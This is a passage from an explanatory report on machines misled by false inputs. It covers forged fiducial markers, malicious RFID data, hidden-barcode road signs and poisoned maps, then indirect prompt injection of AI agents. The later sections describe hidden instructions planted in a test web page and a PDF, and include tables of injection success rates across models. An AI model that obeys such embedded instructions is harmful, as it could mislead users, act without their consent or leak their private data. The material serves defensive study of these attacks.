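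*Linking Physical Objects to Their Digital Twins via Fiducial Markers* (2021) argues that fiducial markers are less protected than QR codes because their patterns have no room for error-correction data or checksums. This understates their protection against damage. Valid patterns differ from one another in several cells, so software can correct small errors, including deliberate edits, much as it would with error-correction data. But the paper is right that somebody can cover a whole code with a new one, and the differences between patterns don't prevent that.

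The protection has limits even against ordinary damage and bad conditions. Tourani and colleagues found both missed and false detections in dim light, although Li writes that these errors normally have no chance of occurring. Tourani's team took 18 pictures at each light level of a 6-centimetre printed ArUco marker one metre from the camera. At 15 lux, much darker than an ordinary office, the software identified the marker in 13 pictures. At the darkest level, it identified the marker in only one picture and reported markers that did not exist in eight, typically because a grid or net in the background resembled a marker.

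*Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems* (2025) lists fog, sun glare and shadow as further problems for drones, and describes neural networks as a more robust way to find markers. They may well be, but they could also reintroduce the vulnerability to adversarial patches that fixed rules avoid.

### Security studies of robots and drones

Researchers have published far less about false fiducial markers than about altered traffic signs. In 2021, *Linking Physical Objects to Their Digital Twins via Fiducial Markers* reported finding no article on manipulating fiducial markers, although attackers were already using altered QR codes to send people to fraudulent websites.

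*Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2023) describes simulations of a drone that had to follow a vehicle carrying an ArUco marker and, in a second task, land on it. The attacker had access to the drone's data and altered the camera images so that the marker appeared to be somewhere else. When the attacker also altered the other sensor readings to match, the drone in the landing task ended up a metre from the marker. Two anomaly detectors, programs that look for inconsistent behaviour, raised the alarm about 1% of the time, no more often than without an attack.

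Altering the images alone worked much less well, because the altered images no longer agreed with the drone's other sensors. In one of the two tasks, one detector caught 79% of attacks that moved the drone by 0.4 metres, and the other caught 42%. Both caught every attack that moved it by 0.6 metres or more. These results are good evidence for comparing a camera's reading with other sensors when the threat is tampering inside the drone. The team did not test false markers on the ground. The camera would record such a marker accurately, so its images need not conflict with the drone's motion.

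Liang and colleagues looked for failures that occur without an attacker. In a simulator, they varied the weather and light, scattered leaves and snow, and trained moving objects to block the drone's view of the marker or collide with the drone. Their method raised the rate of unsafe outcomes by up to 18.35% compared with earlier test methods, and they reproduced most of the types of failure with real drones. The figure measures how well the method finds failures and is not a good guide to how often drones fail in service. The study does show that a drone can fail to detect a genuine, correctly placed marker when it needs it.

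The risk from a false marker depends on who can reach the floor or the pad. Li considers forgery unlikely to be a problem in closed warehouses, where the operator controls every tag. Amazon allows only authorised specialists into its robots' areas, which is consistent with Li's view but does not protect against a specialist's mistake.

Public places are harder to control. Li's example is an automated bus with an AprilTag on its roof. Cameras at a junction detect the tag, calculate the bus's position and send it to the bus, which helps where large vehicles surround the bus and lane lines end. If another vehicle displays a copy of the tag, the cameras may be unable to distinguish it from the bus. Li proposes putting the tag on an electronic display. When the cameras report a duplicate, the bus changes the tag's pattern and sends them the new number. If the attacker copies the new pattern too,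 the bus and the cameras synchronize the next tag change and the picture to an exact moment. Li reports no test against an attacker, and the procedure begins only after the cameras have detected the duplicate.

*Secure Encoded Instruction Graphs for End-to-End Data Validation in Autonomous Robots* (2020) reports a physical test of a related idea, in which a robot matched QR codes in an office against stored hashes. Proving that a digitally signed tag is authentic and that a genuine tag has not been moved are separate problems. None of these studies documents an attack on a working warehouse, landing pad or bus. The concern about forged markers is based on how the codes work and on the record of QR-code fraud. Attackers may have had little reason to try, or companies may not have reported attacks.

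### Malicious radio tags in 2006

The data on a radio tag could also attack the software that processed it. In *Is Your Cat Infected with a Computer Virus?* (2006), Rieback, Crispo and Tanenbaum pointed out that people were often suspicious of radio-tag systems as a whole but trusted the data from each tag. Security specialists had considered fake tags with properly formatted data, such as a false product number, but had not expected a tag's data to take control of the database or program behind the reader.

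The paper warned of two well-known attacks. In SQL injection, a database treats part of the text it receives as a command. In a buffer overflow, the data are too long for the memory a program has set aside, and the excess can change what the program does. According to RFID Journal's *Can Tag Viruses Infect RFID Systems?*, the team carried out both in its trials and found that a tag could open a back door to the server. Rieback told the magazine that security professionals knew many of these attacks but "no one expects these attacks to come from an RFID tag".

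In its laboratory trials, the team tested commercial databases but used its own middleware, the software that connects the reader to the database. The trials therefore showed what software written without enough care would allow, but not how many companies were running such software or whether any shops or warehouses had been infected.

Rieback and colleagues recommended ordinary precautions, such as checking the length of the data and filtering out special characters. These can stop software from running a tag's data as a command, but a false product number of the right length would still pass. Proof of a tag's origin could expose a forged number, but software that doesn't check its input would still be at risk if a trusted supplier's tag contained something harmful.

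### Road signs with a second message

People can at least see a printed marker, and may notice if somebody tears it or covers it. Some codes remove even that check.

In 2017, 3M and Michigan's transport department put up 15 signs with hidden barcodes in roadworks on Interstate 75 near Detroit. Each barcode was a film that let visible light through but blocked part of the near-infrared, so drivers saw an ordinary sign while a car with an infrared lamp and a suitable camera could detect the code. Snyder and colleagues write that a code can contain the sign's message, its precise coordinates, and the dates of installation and maintenance. They wanted cars to get this information without having to interpret the sign, and cited a 2016 test in which software read the number on only about 84% of speed-limit signs. They also expected the codes to help where roadworks had made an HD map wrong.

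After 3M improved the system, its test car read the codes from an average of 95 metres away by day and 86 metres by night. At 90 km/h, the highest speed in the trial, a car travels 95 metres in just under four seconds. The team wanted a range of about 150 metres for highway speeds. Its paper covers wear, weather and obstruction, but not forgery. The six message blocks in the version on the road hold 48 bits, far too few for an ordinary digital signature.

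The signs were part of a larger trial. ForConstructionPros' *How Connected Vehicles Make Work Zones Safer* describes ten orange barrels with embedded barcodes along three miles of the same roadworks. Manufacturers used the barrels to test how vehicles interpreted the messages. In a pilot study for the Illinois Center for Transportation, researchers tried another invisible marking for roadworks, an electromagnetic signature in the pavement.

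The effect of a false code depends on how much the car is allowed to do in response. Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Testing of New Technology for Traffic Signs Shows Great Promise* suggests that a hidden code could alert a car that it is going the wrong way, and that the car could then brake or call the emergency services. This could save the life of an incapacitated driver. But if the code were wrong, a driver who saw nothing unusual on the sign might not understand why the car had braked.

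When it announced the Michigan project, 3M (2017) said the new materials would allow for redundancy. A hidden code can back up a camera that misreads the printed sign. But when the code and the words disagree, the car needs a rule for choosing between them, and a passer-by can check only the words.

### Liquid-crystal markers for buildings

Tourani and colleagues make hidden fiducial markers, called iMarkers, from microscopic liquid-crystal spheres. The spheres reflect a chosen colour of light, which may be ultraviolet or infrared, and polarise it circularly so that a camera with the right filter can detect it. Ultraviolet versions are invisible to the naked eye even on glass, while infrared ones can be faintly visible. The team hopes the markers will help robots detect windows and mirrors, and can be used in places where people would find printed ones ugly.

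In the dim-light test, the software identified an infrared iMarker in 14 of 18 pictures at the darkest level, compared with one for the printed marker. Some of that advantage probably came from the infrared lamp, which the researchers used only for the iMarker. Printed markers did slightly better in normal light, where a 7-centimetre iMarker had about the same range as a 6-centimetre printed one.

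*Linking Physical Objects to Their Digital Twins via Fiducial Markers* proposes such markers for whole buildings. Construction robots would use them to find the right bricks, and later robots would use them to navigate the finished building. Workers would wear them on helmets and suits so that a crane could stop if a worker was in its path. The paper presents this as a second layer of safety, which is important because a crane that relied on markers alone might miss a worker whose markers were covered in mud.

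Nobody walking through such a building could see whether a marker was missing, damaged or covered by another. A decorator could paint over one without knowing it was there. The paper argues that invisibility also hinders attackers, who would need special equipment to see the original marker and their own changes. That equipment may not be hard to get, since Tourani's team stresses that its cameras use affordable, standard parts.

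The paper's stronger argument is that the markers are hard to copy. The spheres settle in a different random arrangement in each marker, and the authors consider it practically impossible to reproduce. They based this argument on the optics and left a full security analysis to future work. A robot also has to be close to the marker to examine the arrangement. From a distance it reads only the overall pattern, and the authors accept that somebody with the manufacturing equipment could block genuine markers and add false ones that mislead it. They suggest regularly sending a dedicated robot to inspect the markers up close.

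## False and outdated map data

A wrong map entry can affect every vehicle that uses the map, while an altered sign affects only the vehicles that pass it. The map error is also invisible from the roadside. The clearest cases of harm involve human drivers using navigation apps, often with no attacker. Research on attacks against the maps of automated vehicles is newer and relies on recorded drives and test vehicles.

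### What a map adds to live sensing

An HD map describes parts of the road that a vehicle's sensors cannot yet detect, such as the lanes around a corner or more than 200 metres ahead. It records the type, colour and width of each lane boundary, along with signs, poles and traffic lights (Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues, *High Definition Map Mapping and Update*, 2024).

The map also helps a vehicle find its own position. The vehicle gets a rough location from satellite positioning, then refines it by matching the lane lines and poles that its camera or lidar detects to those in the map. This can reduce the error to a few centimetres, but the accuracy depends on how well the road is maintained. Wijaya and colleagues warn that faded lane lines can disrupt this matching and may even lead to accidents.

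Companies such as HERE build HD maps by sending out survey vehicles with lidar, radar, cameras and precise satellite positioning. Software combines the recordings into a three-dimensional model, and people then label the lanes and check the result. The vehicles are expensive, so companies have few of them and cannot revisit every road often.

Ordinary cars can help keep maps current by uploading what their sensors detect. A server combines the reports, and the company sends the revised map back to the fleet. These cars' sensors are less accurate than those on dedicated mapping vehicles, so the server has to distinguish real changes from bad measurements. *CleanMAP* (2025) gives each local map a confidence score and merges the high-scoring ones into the main map. *RTMap* (2025) uses one system to locate the car in the stored map, detect changes such as altered lanes, and update the map from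 repeated journeys.

### Where false data can enter

The original survey is the hardest stage for an outsider to tamper with, because the mapping company controls the vehicles and the software. Someone could still alter a sign before the survey vehicle passed, and the map would still show the false sign after a road crew had removed it. Honest mistakes are more likely than tampering. Wijaya and colleagues describe making and updating HD maps as slow and prone to error.

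Crowd reports are easy to falsify because anyone with a phone or a connected car can send them. Attackers can also target the update channel, which carries data between vehicles and the map server. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey of attacks, describes two methods. In a Sybil attack, one person creates many fake drivers with false positions. In message falsification, an attacker intercepts a vehicle's report and changes it before it reaches the server, which then passes the false information to other vehicles. Encryption can protect messages in transit, but it doesn't stop fake drivers from sending false reports.

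### False traffic jams

In a 2020 performance, the German artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 second-hand phones through Berlin. Each phone had its own Google account and SIM card, Android Authority reported. The cart could turn an empty street from green to red on Google Maps, which then directed drivers elsewhere, according to *Google Maps Hacks*, the Japan Media Arts Festival's page for an award the work received.

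The phones were in the street and moving at walking pace, so they did not have to report anything false. Google wrongly inferred that each slow phone meant a slow car. Checking the phones' positions would therefore not have exposed the trick.

Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2020), in *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps*, were more worried about people creating such jams remotely, without gathering any phones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, had already done this on Waze, a navigation app owned by Google. They wrote software that looked like a moving car to Waze's server. On an empty road, one slow simulated car produced a jam on the map. In the largest test, a single server ran 1,000 simulated cars, which moved along a remote Texas highway at 15 mph. The jam appeared after five minutes and lasted for the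 rest of the hour-long test.

To avoid misleading real drivers, the team chose empty roads, worked mostly between 3 and 5 a.m., and stopped two tests when real users came near. On a busier road, real cars would have reported normal speeds, so the team simulated both slow and normal-speed cars to learn how Waze combined conflicting reports. They found that it gave extra weight to the larger group. If three cars report 10 mph and one reports 30, the ordinary average is 15 mph, but the team's inferred formula gives about 11. This rule is sensible when one phone is faulty or its owner has stopped for petrol, but it works badly when someone can fake most of the cars.

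Wang and colleagues also submitted false reports of accidents and roadworks to Waze. Each false event stayed on the map for about half an hour unless two users in a row said it was not there. These events also spread to Google Maps, which displayed them without verification, but the false traffic jams did not spread. The results describe Waze's design at the time, and the company has since had a decade to improve its defences.

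The team proposed a defence that checks whether phones have been physically close to each other. The server would instruct one phone to broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi and a second phone to send the code back, which it could do only if it was nearby. On a highway at about 65 mph, the exchange worked 98% of the time when the two cars were less than 80 metres apart. Over several months, real cars would accumulate many such encounters with one another. Simulated cars could have encounters only with each other and the attacker's few real phones, so they would stand out as a separate cluster. The team tested the detection of these clusters in simulations.

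Proof of meeting would raise the price of a false car from almost nothing to the price of a phone. That would stop an attack that needs thousands of false cars, but perhaps not one like Weckert's handcart, whose 99 phones were real and could have exchanged codes with passing cars.

### Vandalism of OpenStreetMap

Volunteers edit OpenStreetMap much as they edit Wikipedia, and some people vandalize it. According to *Defacing the map* (2014), spam is one of the most threatening forms of this vandalism because it has a profit motive. The paper also describes OSMPatrol, an early program that flagged suspicious edits based mainly on the contributor's reputation. It had difficulty telling malicious edits from merely poor ones. Volunteers need that distinction when deciding whether to block someone, but a vehicle following the map would make the same error after either kind of edit.

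Later work replaced fixed rules with machine learning. *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap* (2022) presents a model called OVID and argues that detection has to consider the place, the user's behaviour and the meaning of the edit, because vandalism takes many forms. Researchers cannot easily measure how quickly volunteers find vandalism, because OpenStreetMap does not specify which earlier edit a reversal corrects.

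### Maps that a vehicle makes for itself

Some companies avoid some of the work of updating maps by having each vehicle build a local map as it drives. A neural network turns images from cameras mounted around the vehicle into a map of road edges, lane dividers and crossings. This map cannot be months out of date, but it inherits the weaknesses of vision models.

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, found that online map construction models tend to draw the two sides of a road alike. The team chose 100 scenes in which one edge of the road turned off and the other went nearly straight. Without any interference, a widely used model called MapTR drew about a third of the scenes as symmetrical, and another model, VectorMapNet, drew 60 of them that way.

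The team then digitally added a patterned board beside the road in 100 such scenes. The planning software could not reach at least one of its destinations in 44% of scenes, up from 27%. In a second attack, a planned path crossed the real edge of the road in 21% of scenes, up from 10%. Attacks that used the same number of attempts but did not exploit the bias raised these figures to at most 34% and 14%.

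In trials at eight places on closed roads, a printed board made the mapping model draw a turn as a straight road in seven cases, compared with one case without the board. Attempts to make a turn appear too early worked in only two cases. The trials ran the test vehicle's images through the model, so they measured errors in the map, not in the driving. The boards did not work at night. In one trial, a passing vehicle briefly hid the turn and caused the model to draw a straight road without any attack.

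Extra training on asymmetrical roads reduced the share of unreachable destinations under attack by up to 11% and the share of unsafe paths by up to 3%. Lou and colleagues expect commercial systems to have the same bias but did not test those systems, which are closed.

*TwinIR*, by much of the same team, reports a stronger attack. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) aimed near-infrared light at the cameras, without altering the road, and raised the rate of unreachable destinations by 25 to 28 percentage points and the rate of unsafe paths by 19 to 20. The study also helps explain why earlier attacks sometimes failed. If one edge of the road remained clearly visible, the model could often use it to recover the true shape of the other.

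Lou and colleagues warn that a vehicle could upload its false local map to a shared one and mislead every vehicle that relies on the shared map. A filter based on the model's confidence might not catch the error, because in their measurements the model's confidence was higher when it wrongly drew a road as symmetrical than when it drew an asymmetrical one. Requiring several vehicles to agree would help against a passing truck, but less against a board that stayed beside the road all day.

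These maps can change from one moment to the next even when nothing disturbs them. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) shows a lane divider disappearing from the map for a single frame, which left the planning software unable to choose between changing lanes and going straight.

### Errors without an attacker

On 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson drowned in Hickory, North Carolina, after driving off a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. His family sued Google, alleging that Google Maps had directed him across it. Schoenbaum (2023), in *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge*, reports that the court filing included emails from a resident who had told Google about the bridge in September 2020. Google confirmed two months later that it was reviewing the suggestion, but the family claimed that it took no further action.

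State troopers also found no barriers or warning signs at the bridge. The developer's company no longer existed, and no public authority maintained the bridge. Paxson was driving through an unfamiliar neighbourhood at night, so he had little besides the map to go on. If the allegations are right, the map company had the correction for two years, so faster detection of changes would not have saved him unless someone had also acted on the report.

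A map can also show an open road as closed. In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed and sent its traffic down a single-lane road. Each driver who followed the app made a reasonable choice, but together they blocked the smaller road, which could not carry them all. deCourville (2026) reported in *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* that some drivers had to reverse to get out, and Loupia (2026) reported in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* that residents of three villages could not leave their homes. Google said it had fixed the error, but users still reported problems days later. A similar error had affected several German motorways during a busy holiday period in June 2025.

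Automatic expiry limits how long some errors last. Google Maps normally deletes a driver's report of a crash or an obstacle if nobody confirms it, which removes false reports as well as old ones. In October 2026 this stopped working in places such as Chicago, and reports stayed up for hours or days, according to *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026). Map entries for roads and bridges cannot expire this way, because most of those roads and bridges still exist, so an outdated entry stays on the map until somebody removes it.

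*Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested automated mapping on a university campus with roads under construction and describes finding every change on the ground as an unsolved problem. *SceneEdited* (2025) notes that detecting a change is not enough to update a three-dimensional map, because images may show that something has moved without giving its exact new shape.

*NavMapFusion* (2025) measured how an incomplete map affects a vehicle that also has working cameras. Its model draws a local map from camera images with the help of an ordinary navigation map. The researchers imitated an outdated navigation map by deleting some of its roads. With more than 70% of the lines missing, the model did worse than a similar one that had no navigation map. It sometimes left out roads that the cameras could see, because the navigation map did not have them.

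### A correct map in the wrong place

A vehicle with a perfect map can still make errors if it miscalculates its position, because it will use accurate data for the wrong street. Correcting the map would not help, and a fault in satellite positioning could affect many vehicles at once.

*NavMapFusion* tested wrong maps separately from missing roads. The model's average precision was 26.6% with the correct map and 22.4% without a map. It fell to 17.8% with the map of a different place where the vehicle had also driven, and to 20.1% with a map centred on a random point, possibly nowhere near a road. The plausible wrong map lowered precision more than the implausible one, presumably because the model was less likely to disregard it.

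The researchers then retrained the model, giving it a map of the wrong place in 10% of cases. Its score with a wrong map rose from 17.8% to 24.0%, but its score with the right map fell from 26.6% to 24.7%. The model had learned to depend less on the map, so it gained less from a correct one.

False position reports can also put false information on a map. The simulated cars on Waze sent invented coordinates to the server, which then showed a traffic jam on every user's map. The phones of drivers who avoided the jam would still have located them accurately.

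### When the map says 80 and the sign says 50

Suppose an automated car is approaching a village. Its map gives a speed limit of 80 km/h, but a sign ahead appears to show 50. The sun is low, and the camera can't read the number reliably.

When a car's camera reads a lower speed limit than the one stored in its map, the council may have lowered the limit since the last survey, or a road crew may have put up a temporary sign. But the sign could also apply to a side road, the camera could have misread it, or somebody could have planted it. The car might even be on a different road from the one it looked up. Map standards don't make clear how far to trust the stored limit. Wijaya and colleagues describe one standard that groups speed limits with volatile data such as traffic conditions, and another that puts traffic rules in a layer that changes over days or longer.

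If the limit is really 50 km/h and the car follows the map, it enters the village at 80 km/h. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would need about 57 metres to stop, compared with 28 metres from 50 km/h. Where the slower car would have stopped, the faster one would still be travelling at about 74 km/h.

If the limit is really 80 km/h and the car follows the sign, it loses 27 seconds per kilometre. Traffic behind may also approach 30 km/h faster than the car is moving, which is dangerous if the car brakes suddenly but less so if it slows down gently. Driving at 65 km/h as a compromise would be wrong whichever limit is correct.

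Let *p* be the probability that the sign's limit of 50 is correct rather than the map's 80, *F* the harm from wrongly driving at 80, and *S* the harm from wrongly driving at 50. The expected harm from trusting the map is *pF*, and from trusting the sign it is (1 − *p*)*S*, so the car should slow down if *p* is greater than *S*/(*S* + *F*). If speeding through the village is ten times as harmful as driving too slowly, the threshold is 1/11, and the car should slow down even if the sign is probably wrong, as long as *p* is above about 9%. The camera's confidence score is not enough to estimate *p*, which also depends on the age of the map entry and on how often signs in such places are false.

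If cars always obeyed the lower number, anyone with a printed sign could slow the traffic, even to the 5 km/h that one car displayed in the tests by Ma and colleagues. But *S* varies. Driving at 5 km/h on a fast road could cause a serious collision, so the threshold rises steeply, and the same formula can then favour the map.

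## How web content becomes an instruction to an AI agent

A false sign or map entry gives a machine wrong information. A web page can misinform an AI agent in the same way, but it can also change the agent's task, because the agent receives both the page and the user's request as text.

### The parts of a website meant for software

Several parts of a website are meant mainly for software, including structured data, accessibility labels and llms.txt, and AI agents can read many of them.

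| Part | What it is for | Who normally notices it |
|---|---|---|
| Page metadata | Gives the page's title, summary, author, date and preview picture to search engines and social networks | Visitors see some of it in browser tabs and link previews |
| Structured data | Labels facts such as a price or rating so that software can extract them | Hardly anyone |
| Accessibility labels | Name buttons and describe pictures | People who use screen readers |
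| Response headers | Tell the browser what type of file is coming, how long to keep a copy, or that the page has moved | Web developers |
| llms.txt | Describes the site to language models | Anyone who opens the file, which few visitors do |
| Tool descriptions | Explain to an agent what functions the site offers, such as a product search, and what data each one needs | Developers |

Site owners can write anything they like in most of these parts. The metadata of Saxton's *Hidden prompts in web content* (2026), an article about a test of AI agents, gives the time of publication and describes the article's cartoon, including the colour of a robot's hoodie. The metadata of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) includes the company's praise for its new model.

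Tool descriptions carry a particular risk because they are meant to guide what an agent does. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which covers 116 papers on attacks and defences, Chu (2026) warns that a malicious tool provider can hide instructions in the descriptions to extract private data. The agent cannot distinguish such a provider from an honest one.

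Visible text on a page can also carry instructions, and the page's owner may not have written all of it. Anthropic counts every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script as a possible channel for malicious instructions. An agent that visits only reputable sites could still encounter them in a product review written by a stranger.

Some instructions to software are legitimate. Anthropic's crawler follows robots.txt, for example, and Saxton found a software company's documentation with an instruction for any AI reading it to fetch an index file first. An agent has to judge whether following each instruction would serve its user, because ignoring them all would mean missing useful ones.

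### How a page joins the user's request

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection. It argued that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions.

Suppose a user asks an agent what the council charges for bin collections. The agent's software sends the model this question, the developer's instructions, and a list of tools the model may use. The model responds with a request to open the council's page. The software fetches the page's code, reduces it to text, and adds the text to the conversation after the user's question. It then runs the model again on the whole conversation, which is a single stream of text, and the model produces an answer or another tool request based on everything in it.

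Developers usually label the model's input to show which words came from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to give the user more authority. But this training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the labels. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection, which Rieback and colleagues tried with radio tags, by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no separate input whose contents it will reliably treat only as data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

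Chu traces every surveyed attack on agents' use of tools to "principal trust inversion", meaning misplaced trust in who may give orders. One person classified all the papers, so this may not hold for every attack, but the explanation fits how the attacks work.

Converting a page to text can also bring in words that no visitor sees. On 15 September 2026, Saxton briefly published a fake council page about bin collections. The page showed visitors an annual price of £52, but it also contained six instructions to AI systems, most of them hidden. Software that extracts text generally ignores the styling that hides words on the screen, so four of the six instructions reached the model with nothing to distinguish them from the collection days.

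Saxton then asked his home system about the bins in three ways, one of them through an agent that could run commands, write files and send email. Each time, the system gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text, and did not follow them. He later checked for new files, tasks, emails or agents and found none. Saxton does not rely on the result, because "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control". The test also covered only one page and one system.

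Models have more difficulty with hidden text that does not look like an attack. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes two PDF versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page. One version had extra text that only software could read, including a sixth problem. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, prepared answer sheets for both versions. They did not comply with hidden requests to identify themselves or produce a cryptographic signature, but both solved the sixth problem.

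Both assistants also noted that the problem was not on the printed page, so a teacher reading the answers could have spotted the addition. The test shows that a model can reject orders addressed to it and still accept an addition to its work, but with only one run per assistant and version, it cannot show how often this happens. The added algebra problem was harmless, but an item added to a shopping list in the same way would cost the user money.

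### Wrong answers, unwanted actions and leaked data

Saxton's six instructions covered three kinds of harm. One was to tell the user, wrongly, that the bin subscription was free. Four called for unwanted actions: writing a file, running a command, creating a task and starting another agent. The last was to leak data by emailing his configuration files to an outside address.

An agent that can only read a page and reply can still give a wrong answer, so taking away its other tools does not remove this risk. The damage depends on what the user does next. A user who believes that the bins are free will find out when the bill arrives, but one who asks for the best pension may never learn that a hidden sentence affected the recommendation. Several research teams have measured such changes in recommendations and rankings, according to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026).

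A false price on a page, like a false road sign, can mislead an agent without prompt injection. An instruction injected into one piece of text, such as a review, can also change how the agent treats everything else it has read.

An agent can take an unwanted action only if it has a tool that can carry it out, so an agent that can only read cannot buy anything, whatever the page contains. Browser agents are harder to restrict because many ordinary tasks require them to open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. The same permission may let an agent click to open a menu or to confirm a purchase.

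Leaks require access to private data and a way to send it out. An agent that summarises a user's inbox and can also send email has both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls this combination especially dangerous and points out that attackers do not have to choose their victims. One malicious web page or shared document can affect any agent that reads it. Removing either permission would prevent this kind of leak but also make the agent less useful.

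Chu describes how a document that an agent finds during a routine search could corrupt its long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. By then the agent may have different permissions, and the user is unlikely to connect the two events.

### How often current agents comply

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, covers a browser test with 110 scenarios and ten attempts in each. Professional testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. A program checked whether each attack succeeded.

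Without safeguards against injection, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 (2.64%) succeeded. None succeeded in auto mode, which adds *probes* that inspect incoming content for apparent instructions and a second program that blocks actions that look dangerous. Anthropic's browser products always run the probes, so the 2.64% rate applies to the model alone, not to a product that anyone can use.

The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded in this test and in tests of agents that write code or operate a computer through its screen. The results with safeguards are for auto mode in the browser test and for probes alone in the other tests.

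| Test | Model | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, 110 scenarios | Fable 5.1 | 10 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | Opus 5 | 10 | 2.09% | 0% |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | Sonnet 5 | 10 | 0.28% | 0% |
| Computer screen, 14 scenarios | Fable 5.1 | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios, earlier attacker | Fable 5.1 | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
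| Coding, 40 scenarios, earlier attacker | Opus 5 | 200 | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 200 | 90.93% | 18.21% |

The two coding attackers are versions of Shade, an automated system from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, which raised the success rate against Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90% in the same scenarios. A low success rate may therefore show only that the attacks were weak.

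Anthropic describes the stronger test as highly permissive. Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, while real attackers usually do not know exactly what system they face and risk detection with each attempt. This is a fair reason not to treat the 90% result as a forecast of real attacks. The browser result of zero may instead understate the risk, because its attacks came from tests on an older model and nobody had adapted them to auto mode. Even for attacks of the same kind, zero successes in 1,100 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%.

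Another safeguard probably made some of Fable 5.1's results worse. When filters detect a request that might involve hacking or biology, they pass it to an older model. Sessions that switched made up about 16% of the browser attempts but 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Fable 5.1 complied in about 0.9% of the attempts it handled alone. In the stronger coding test, every successful attack came through the older model, although Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself. The combined rate is still the one that matters to users, because they use the whole system.

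Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that it built with partners, including the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies, to compare models from different developers. The version in the September card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen from public competitions because they worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, but tested the others through their public services, which may have included such protections.

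In OpenAI's own tests of its GPT-5.6 models, an average of 3.77% of attack attempts succeeded against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Luna had the lowest rate in these tests but the highest in the July version of Gray Swan's benchmark, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time against Luna, 30.4% against Terra and 20.0% against Sol. A ranking of models from one set of attacks may therefore not hold for another.

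*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a test by Gray Swan on 85 recorded agent sessions, warns that Shade trained against Claude models. Shade's attacks may therefore suit Claude's weaknesses better than those of other models, so comparisons that use Shade could make the other models look safer than they are.

Developers have since released newer models, including Fable 5.2 on 9 November and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

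Comparison with older results suggests considerable progress. In 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without mitigations and 11.2% with them. When it launched a new version of its browser extension later that year, it reported figures of 8.0% and 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, against an attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attackers of Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In September, attackers with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only two of 14 scenarios. These figures indicate progress but are a less reliable guide to its size, because the tests changed.

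### From a success rate to a user's risk

All these rates apply only when the agent encounters an attack. Anthropic chose its browser scenarios so that the model always encountered one. A user's risk also depends on how often agents come across malicious instructions on real websites, which researchers have to measure separately.

As with altered road signs, attack success rates depend on what counts as success. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* describes a benchmark called WASP that separates partial progress towards the attacker's goal from reaching it. An agent that opens a malicious link and then stops has made partial progress.

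*AgentCanary* (2026), an independent benchmark, identifies repetition as the main danger, since even a moderate attack success rate adds up as agents do more on their own. In the July version of Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. The formula used for false road signs gives a 38% chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed, but the measured figure was 20.0%.

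The gap suggests that the attempts were not independent and that some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. Anthropic's browser test shows the same pattern. Its 29 successful attacks affected only ten of the 110 scenarios, but they would have affected about 26 if they had been spread at random. A user's risk may therefore be lower or much higher than the average rate implies, depending on how often their agent does vulnerable kinds of tasks.

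## Hidden instructions found on the public web

Several teams have searched the public web for hidden instructions to AI systems. Such instructions are rare, and most are jokes or attempts to keep away scrapers (programs that copy web pages in bulk). Security companies have also found a few pages designed to make agents spend their users' money.

### How common they are

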